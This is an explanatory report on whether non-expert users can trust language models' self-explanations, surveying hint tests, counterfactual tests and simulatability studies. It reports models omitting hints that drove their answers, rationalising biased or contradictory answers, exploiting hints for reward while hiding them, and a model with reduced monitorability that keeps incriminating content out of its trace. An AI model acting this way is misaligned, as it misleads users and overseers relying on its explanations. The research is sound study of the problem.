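# Can people who are not experts trust the explanations that language models write?

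## What counts as a model's explanation, and what trust in it means

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. People use language models through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to ask about symptoms, leases, tax and homework. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it will write an explanation in ordinary prose, which researchers call a self-explanation.

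Even before language models, people wanted machines to explain their outputs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes how explainable AI grew up around narrow systems that did one job reliably, but in terms that users could not follow. The task then was mostly to translate those terms for users. Language models, by contrast, easily produce readable explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones, and nothing guarantees that an explanation describes what went on inside the model.

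### Two patients

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. A model reads a patient's profile and answers whether the patient has heart disease. It then reads a second profile, identical except for the patient's age, and its answer changes, so age seems to have made the difference. Suppose the model's explanation discusses chest pain, blood pressure and cholesterol but not age. Every medical statement in it may be true, and a cardiologist might agree with it, but it doesn't fully explain the model's answer because it omits the one factor shown to have affected that answer.

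The second profile is a counterfactual, a version of an input that a tester has changed to see whether the answer changes. One changed answer is not quite proof, because a model can give different answers to the same input on different runs (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). A careful tester would therefore repeat the comparison. The explanation lacks faithfulness, which means accuracy about what produced the model's answer.

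### The texts that people call explanations

Many current models write out their working before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, to account for it or defend it. The order limits which can have influenced the other. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as probabilities, where x is the question, y the answer and z the explanation. A model that answers first draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y), so the explanation depends on the answer and cannot have shaped it. A model that explains first draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the answer could depend on the explanation.

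A reasoning trace can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer. The second formula still contains x, so the model can take its answer straight from the question without using the trace. Sun accepts that a coherent trace may rationalise an answer after the fact. Palod and colleagues complain that people nevertheless read traces as "provenance explanations", or records of where an answer came from. They cite experiments in which meaningless traces still led models to correct answers.

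Users of the big commercial models mostly do not see the reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page for Claude developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The full reasoning comes back with the answer in encrypted form. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on many recent models it is hidden unless they ask for it. On several Claude models, a user who asks for the internal reasoning in the reply itself may be refused.

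OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the equivalent page for the GPT models, describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. The sample summary there, for a question about the capital of France, is written in the first person and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm. A reader could easily mistake it for a transcript of thought. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise offers "thought summaries" in place of the model's raw thoughts. These pages concern the developers' interfaces, and what an app shows depends on who built it. A summary adds a step at which accuracy can fail, because it has to match the trace, which in turn has to match what the model did. A reader who has only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders have to take the company's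 word for it.

A language model can also explain a decision it did not make. For example, a bank's credit-scoring program might come with a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the score, and a language model might turn those numbers into a paragraph for the applicant. This paragraph is not a self-explanation, because it explains the scoring program rather than the language model. Herrewijnen and colleagues think this is a promising way to reach people without technical training, but they warn that the language model can over-interpret the numbers, omit some of them or invent causes.

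### Justification and report

The word "why" is ambiguous in all of these texts. It can mean "Why is this answer right?", which calls for a justification. A reader can check a justification against the world by looking in a medical textbook, asking a second doctor or reading the lease. It can also mean "Why did the model give this answer?", which calls for a report. A reader can check that only by testing the model, for instance by changing the patient's age and seeing what happens to the answer.

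A single explanation can seem to answer both questions. In the two-patient case, the explanation might be a decent justification and a bad report, and the reader couldn't tell from its wording which of the two it was meant to be.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when a user asks a model to explain its output, the explanation is just more generated text. It is not a readout of the mechanism that produced the output, as an engineer's explanation of a machine would be, so the paper proposes calling it an "exoplanation". Whether models really cannot explain themselves is an empirical question, and Mayne and colleagues hold that self-explanations do carry real information about models. Either way, asking a model to report how it produced an output does not make its reply such a report.

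Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning, as part of a wider proposal to judge explanations by their usefulness. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These two positions are in some tension, since the merits of an argument don't depend on what produced it. Perhaps they can be reconciled by considering who is reading. A reader who can test the argument has little need to know where it came from, but one who can't is trusting the source, so it matters a good deal whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the model's answer.

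### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the clearest early distinction between faithfulness and persuasiveness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful, and they complain that researchers keep conflating the two. Correctness is separate from both and means that the answer, and any facts the explanation offers for it, are true.

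Three variations on the heart-disease case show that these qualities don't always occur together. In the first, the model wrongly clears a patient and writes that it did so because the patient is 45 and it clears everyone under 50. If that is what happened, the explanation is perfectly faithful, but the answer is wrong and hardly anyone would find the reason convincing. In the second, the model clears the same patient on age alone but writes a smooth paragraph about normal cholesterol and a reassuring heart trace, when the readings point to disease. That explanation is plausible, but it is false and doesn't give the model's real reason. In the third, the model correctly diagnoses a sick patient, again because of age, and supports the diagnosis with a true but hard-to-read sentence about the slope of the ST segment on an electrocardiogram. The answer and the supporting fact are right, but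 the patient can't understand the sentence and the model didn't use the fact.

Mayne and colleagues found a case in which a model gave a plausible but misleading reason for its choice. They gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a driving dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures, which many people would accept. The researchers then swapped the sexes of the pedestrians. Following the same principle would again have meant going straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

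Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful reader could not detect an unfaithful explanation from the text alone, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are therefore rating plausibility, even if the questionnaire calls it something else. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will offend again, reads the explanation beside it and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with any other kind of explanation.

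Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process behind the answer, so a determined critic can always find some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for a graded measure that would let users judge when an explanation is faithful enough for their purpose. Plausibility is easier to improve, because developers can ask people what they like. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that the demand for friendly interfaces may be making explanations more plausible but less faithful.

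### Trust, reliance and acceptance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling or an action. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from a definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B when A believes that B will act in A's interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. Trust in this sense requires having something at stake. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score has something at stake because the borrower may default.

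Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add that trust is always trust in something specific, which they call a contract. The two contracts that matter for explanations are that the model is right and that it gives its real reasons. They are easy to confuse, but a user can sensibly trust in either one without the other.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that a researcher can observe case by case. Neither guarantees the other. Somebody may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or may trust it highly only because it agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system, and that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning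 less.

Acceptance means taking one particular answer as right, so it is narrower than trust in a system. An experimenter can record it with a single question. It also differs from reliance, which means acting on an answer. A quiz participant can accept an answer and do nothing about it, and an employee with a deadline may act on one they half disbelieve.

To judge whether trust is well placed, researchers use appropriate reliance, which means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A user who accepts every answer from a system that is right nine times in ten ends up with 90% correct answers but has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad, so Raees and Papangelis do not count such compliance as appropriate. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe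 the opposite case, a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time but reliably better for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern gives the user a reason to trust some of the scores, even though the model's overall accuracy is unchanged.

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only when there is a correct answer to check against. The driving dilemma has none, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* raises the same difficulty about personal and moral advice generally. Researchers can still study whether an explanation of such advice is faithful, but they can't score whether people were right to follow the advice.

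### Expert and lay readers

In this report, a lay user is a person who cannot check the answer from their own knowledge of the field. This depends on the question, so a cardiologist asking about a lease is a lay user too. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a patient who may find a diagnosis convincing because it is full of technical terms, while a doctor reading the same text spots flawed reasoning or an invented finding. The plausibility of an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, and an average rating from a mixed group of readers is of little use for judging how plausible any one of them finds it.

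Non-experts also differ in how much they know. Palod and colleagues wanted readers for whom an explanation would matter, so they recruited high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow a solution but not enough to verify it, and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers remark that every explanation would be equally opaque to someone with no science background. Much of the public probably moves between these two positions several times a day.

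Expertise helps people check a model's justifications much more than its reports of how it reached an answer. The doctor can check the medical claims, which the patient can't, but neither can tell whether age affected the model's answer unless one of them runs the comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a study in which even machine learning experts overestimated how faithful explanations were. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices, the group this report is about.

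### What deserved trust would require

Public trust in these explanations is deserved only if the explanation is faithful, the reader understands it, and the reader relies on the answer when it is correct and not when it is wrong. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the next. A faithful explanation can be too technical for its reader, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, and then its faithfulness doesn't help that reader.

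People can learn to rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, even if its explanations are false accounts of how it reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly drove each answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted commas, and they would make better decisions than without the system, although the highlighted text never drove the answer. But the cue they had learned could stop working without warning in the next version of the system. Anyone contesting a decision would also be arguing against a reason that had played no part in it.

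The failure can also come at the last step. Suppose the patient gets a faithful explanation, in plain words, that the model answered as it did because of the patient's age. The patient understands this completely but may have no way to judge whether age alone is a sound basis for the answer, because that is a medical question.

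## Tests of whether the stated reasons moved the answer

Researchers can't tell from an explanation's wording whether it is faithful, so they change the model's input and see how the output responds. Swapping the patient's age in the heart-disease case was a small test of this kind. Testing at scale requires many cases in which researchers already know what caused the answer, and the easiest way to get them is to introduce the cause themselves.

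### The hint test

The planted cause is usually a hint. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards an option the model didn't choose, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then counts how many of the explanations in these switched cases acknowledge the hint.

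Suppose the model answers 100 questions and 40 of its answers switch to the hinted option. If the explanations for 10 of those 40 answers mention the professor, the score is 25%. The score excludes the other 60 questions because there is no sign that the hint affected those answers.

Some of the 40 answers might have switched without the hint. A model's answers vary from run to run, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that they can also change with a question's spacing, capitalisation or punctuation, so adding any sentence may move a few. Researchers can estimate how many from the switches that the hint doesn't explain. Suppose each question has four options, and 8 of the 100 answers moved to an option that was neither the original choice nor the hinted one. Each question has two such options, so chance accounts for about 4 switches per option, and presumably for about 4 of the 40 switches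 to the hinted option. That leaves about 36 that the hint caused. If none of those 4 chance switches came with a mention of the professor, the corrected score is 10 out of 36, or about 28%.

The general correction divides the raw score by 1 − q/((n − 2)p), where n is the number of options, p is the share of answers that switched to the hinted option and q is the share that switched to some other option. Here the divisor is 1 − 0.08/(2 × 0.4), or 0.9. The correction is small because the hint was strong. If only 8 answers had switched to the hinted option, chance could account for half of them.

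The best-known early version is in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and three colleagues. Before each question, they showed models solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on the new question and wrote step-by-step reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this work with showing that the mismatch between stated and actual reasons was more than an occasional error.

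In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models. They planted six kinds of hint in exam-style questions from two collections, MMLU and the harder, graduate-level GPQA. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and those of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it, so length doesn't indicate that a trace is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

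### Newer models, and who does the counting

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. The newest came out around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions from the same two collections, with hints that always pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young did not correct for answers that switched by chance, although he ran every model at the setting that minimises randomness.

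These scores look much better than those in Anthropic's study, but the two studies are hard to compare. Both tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that he used a broader definition of acknowledgement. In his study, newer models scored higher than older ones from the same family, with scores rising from 74.8% to 89.9% for DeepSeek and from 56.3% to 68.3% for Qwen.

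The result also depends on how the traces are judged. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer in each trace depended on the hint. He also tried a looser procedure that counted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, as acknowledging the hint, and had three other models vote on the rest. The table shows the share of switched answers whose traces acknowledged the hint under each procedure.

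| Type of hint | What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase matching, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
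| Stolen key | Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the looser procedure gives a rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% from Claude Sonnet 4. Phrase matching alone gives 74.4%, according to Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). The looser procedure and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most about the professor, probably because a trace can mention the professor's view and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on what the reader needs. A reader who learns that the model saw an expert's opinion has at least been warned of a possible influence, even if the trace doesn't attribute the answer to it.

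Under the stricter judge, models were worst at acknowledging an earlier answer or an expert's opinion and best at acknowledging a stolen answer key. Young thinks training that encourages models to flag ethical violations may explain the difference. This order is unfortunate for lay users, who seldom give a chatbot stolen answers but often tell it what their doctor said or what it told them last week.

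Young also compared the traces with the final answers. This comparison matters more for the public because the large commercial products mostly hide the raw trace. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes the models as suppressing what their traces contain, which may be too strong a word, since a final answer is short and leaves out most of the working. But a user who reads only the final answer gets far less warning than the headline scores suggest.

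### Whether leaving out the hint makes an explanation false

The hint test counts a trace as unfaithful if it omits the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs across many parts at once, so any readable trace leaves things out, and one that omits the hint might still describe other things that affected the answer.

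They first reproduced the negative result. On three small open models, with three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the traces from switched answers failed the test. They then put the failed traces through other tests.

One test replaces the whole reasoning trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had been judged unfaithful passed this test. The figure reached 60% for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, when the hint consisted of black squares marking the suggested option. The idea of corrupting a trace goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence to see when the answer stopped changing. If the answer settles early, the model probably wrote the remaining sentences after its conclusion was fixed. The researchers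 caution that such reasoning can still be faithful, although it has more ways to go wrong.

In another test, researchers train the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then check whether its answer changes when it responds without a trace. A trace passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces that this test could assess passed, under every hint and on every set of questions. Gemma 3, a small Google model, showed the reverse pattern, with more passes when dots replaced the trace than when the model unlearned steps. So the verdict on a model depends a good deal on the test.

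Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times to see whether any explanation would eventually mention the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint, counting only runs that switched to the hinted answer. If n runs switched and c of them mention the hint, it equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 such runs mention the hint, the chance is 20% for one explanation and 78% for five. With the professor hint, Gemma came close to 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With metadata tags or black squares as the hint, faithful@k hardly rose as k increased in any of these small models.

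This measure can't fall as k grows, so a rising curve proves little by itself. Zaman and Srivastava base their argument on the contrast between hints, which they take as a sign that models can report some influences and not others. But a very low rate of mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve, so the model might be mentioning hints at random, only less often for some than for others. In any case, a lay user normally reads one explanation rather than sixteen.

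Their strongest evidence comes from measuring separately how much the hint changes the answer directly and how much it does so by changing the trace. To measure the effect through the trace, the researchers take a trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint, attach it to the question without the hint, and see how much more probable the hinted answer becomes. To measure the direct effect, they add the hint to the question but keep the original trace, which the model wrote without the hint. If the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and trace, and 35% when only the trace changes, the effect through the trace is 25 percentage points. With the professor hint, the effect through the trace was distinguishable from zero for every small model and set of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint.

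The automated judge in this study was poor at detecting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on traces with no hint-related words, and their conclusions held.

They seem right that an omission doesn't show the trace to be irrelevant or its other reasons to be false. They don't claim that all traces are faithful, and the omission remains. If the professor's opinion shaped the steps and the steps shaped the answer, the reader sees what looks like an independent argument for C and doesn't know that the same model would have argued for B without the professor's opinion. The dots test can't fix this either, because it shows only that the text affected the answer, not that what the text says about the answer is accurate.

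### Changing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influence of information already in a question, rather than an artificial planted hint. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with similar strengths. Over 100 trials it preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time, and one explanation praised the experience that comes with age. None of the explanations, before or after the swap, mentioned gender.

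To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues have a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and write versions in which one concept changes or disappears. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The researchers then calculate two numbers for every concept:

- The causal effect is the average, over the changed versions, of D(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x)). Here P(Y | x) is the distribution of answers to the original question, x′ is a changed version, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
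- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they favour the concepts that mattered least. Because 50 answers give a noisy estimate, the researchers fit a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts across questions.

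On 30 questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to rank the models reliably. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, the low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing. Yet changing what they were doing had almost no effect on its answers (0.03), while changing their wealth had a large effect (0.64). When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help.

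Matton and colleagues infer that the mention of social status triggered the model's safety training, and that its explanations misrepresented this as caution about an ambiguous question. They found the same pattern on many other questions. GPT-3.5 more often had the other problem, explanations that hid a social bias. Refusing to judge is arguably good behaviour, unlike the bias, so a single faithfulness score can be higher for the more harmful model, as it was here. Prompting the model to avoid stereotypes didn't make its explanations more faithful.

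The scores were lower on 30 questions from medical licensing exams, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one question, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

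All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and 30 questions per task is a small sample. The method also works less well for related concepts, since changing one may change what a reader would assume about another. Results for newer models are somewhat better. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to list the reasons for their outputs in order of importance. It then tested whether changing a cited feature changed the output, and whether keeping that feature was enough to preserve the output. Features near the top of a model's list generally mattered more than those lower down. The inputs were synthetic, and the main test covered only the top three features on each list, so it couldn't find an important feature that the model left out.

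### Contradictions and missing information

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) look for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, without planting anything in the prompt. They ask a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, has contradicted itself, so its two explanations can't both be sound.

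Gemini 2.5 Flash gave conflicting answers about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no, with the explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable unless a reader compares the two. In other cases, a model gave two different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported its answer.

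The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. To exclude random errors, they meant to count a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The share of correct answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, the model had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that type, and the lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question the model got right less often. When the researchers drew many more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

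GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance. Claude did slightly worse with a much longer allowance, because it invented grounds for answering some questions it had previously declined. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which would produce contradictions without any rationalising. They think rationalising is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

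Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks nearly perfect in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, but its traces omitted the hint in three-quarters of the cases counted in Anthropic's study. The two figures have different denominators because Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those where the model simply knew the answer. Neither figure measures how often everyday explanations are unfaithful.

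Another approach is to test whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the answer. Researchers first applied this idea, called sufficiency, to explanations that consist of highlighted words. They delete all the other words and measure how much the model's score for its original answer falls. A small drop means the highlighted words were nearly enough. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for this drop as s(x) − s(x^R), where s(x) is the score with the full input and s(x^R) is the score with only the highlighted part.

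A free-prose explanation doesn't specify a set of words to keep, so Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, have the model write other inputs that fit the same explanation. In the heart-disease case, the explanation cited chest pain, blood pressure and cholesterol, so the model would invent more patients who match that description. It then answers for each of them, and the researchers compare those answers with the original. If the answers vary, perhaps because the invented patients differ in age, the explanation has left out something that affects the answer. This measure, SCSuff, doesn't require anyone to guess the missing factor in advance.

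The result depends on which alternative inputs one considers. If every invented patient were 45, age could never make a difference and the explanation would look sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever a model's answer can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation is sufficient for some collections of inputs and insufficient for others. They used alternatives generated by the model because these reflect the model's own estimate of what is likely, and they regard this as a favourable setting for it. Even so, they found the explanations generally insufficient, though an insufficient explanation isn't necessarily false.

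They also found that larger and more accurate models did hardly any better. Young likewise found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, in which a model has to state a small change to the input that would reverse its own answer. Larger models were much better at this, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Perhaps larger models are better at finding one thing that would change their answer, but no better at listing everything that did change it. Either way, users can't assume that a more capable model explains itself more faithfully.

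### What developers say, and what passing leaves open

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model's monitorability, or how well someone who reads its trace can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

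Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. A fall in monitorability doesn't prove that Astra's ordinary explanations are less faithful. But even OpenAI, whose staff can read the raw traces, concludes that auditors need other methods as well.

People who work at these companies disagree about how much the traces mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training gives models any incentive to write faithful traces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says its model reasons "like a human would", and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind a mathematical proof it produced in 2026. But the magazine points out that OpenAI had published a rewritten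 summary, which two experts prepared with another model's help.

Outsiders can only test inputs and outputs, and these tests are better at exposing a bad explanation than at confirming a good one. If a hint changes an answer and the explanation omits it, the explanation is incomplete, even if the rest is right. If the model acknowledges the hint, it has passed only for that hint. Nguyen and colleagues criticise all tests that target a feature chosen in advance for this reason, and Arcuschin and colleagues say that consistent answers on their own test are necessary for faithfulness but don't establish it. A model could acknowledge every hint from a professor and still favour women for nursing jobs without mentioning it, and nobody would know until someone thought to swap the candidates' genders.

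## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what the model does next

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model clears a heart patient and explains that his blood pressure and cholesterol are normal. A reader should expect the model to be less likely to clear a similar patient with high cholesterol. If the model is just as likely to clear that patient, the explanation has probably misled the reader about how the model decides.

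Mayne and colleagues test faithfulness on the principle that if an explanation gives the model's real reasons, somebody who reads it should get better at predicting the model's other answers. Their test doesn't require anyone to plant a hint or guess which factor the explanation left out. They also expect it to stay useful longer than the hint test. As models improve, hints change fewer of their answers, so a test that counts unacknowledged hints gradually runs out of cases. Relevant changes to a question should still change the answers of even a very good model.

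### Normalized simulatability gain

Accurate predictions don't by themselves show that an explanation helped. Somebody who knows only that a model cleared a patient of 45 can guess that it would clear a similar patient of 52, and will often be right. Mayne and colleagues therefore collect each prediction twice. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question. It then sees the same material with the model's explanation added. Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

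NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. An explanation that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and one that made no difference would score 0%. A negative score means the predictor did better without the explanation. The score becomes unstable when predictors already do well unaided, because from a starting accuracy of 95%, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 20 points of NSG.

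The result also depends on which new questions the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a model writes that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one gram. The model's answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill would depend on the weight it gives the bill, which a sensible explanation about hummingbirds would not mention. To keep the questions similar, the researchers used existing datasets and paired records that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain.

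The study used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and driving dilemmas. Eighteen models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models then made the predictions. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives the results for eight of the 18 models, averaged over the five predictors. The last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

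| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
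| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The explanations carry information about the models, but even the best removed only about a third of the predictors' errors. A reader who predicted as well as these five models would still be wrong about one time in five. Very small models did worst. Beyond a modest size, more capable models had no clear advantage, and Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest.

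NSG also varied widely by topic, averaging 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means the predictors did clearly worse with its explanations of moral choices than with no explanation.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the new answer wrong after reading it. One example is the driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 cited a principle of inaction and then abandoned it when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on that question. The label covers 5 to 15% of cases and may be a little strong for some of them, since the predictors might have been wrong even without the explanation.

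In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues infer that models mostly struggle to put complicated judgements into words, rather than hiding social bias. Matton and colleagues did find explanations that hid such bias, but they used questions designed to provoke it.

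### Where the gain comes from

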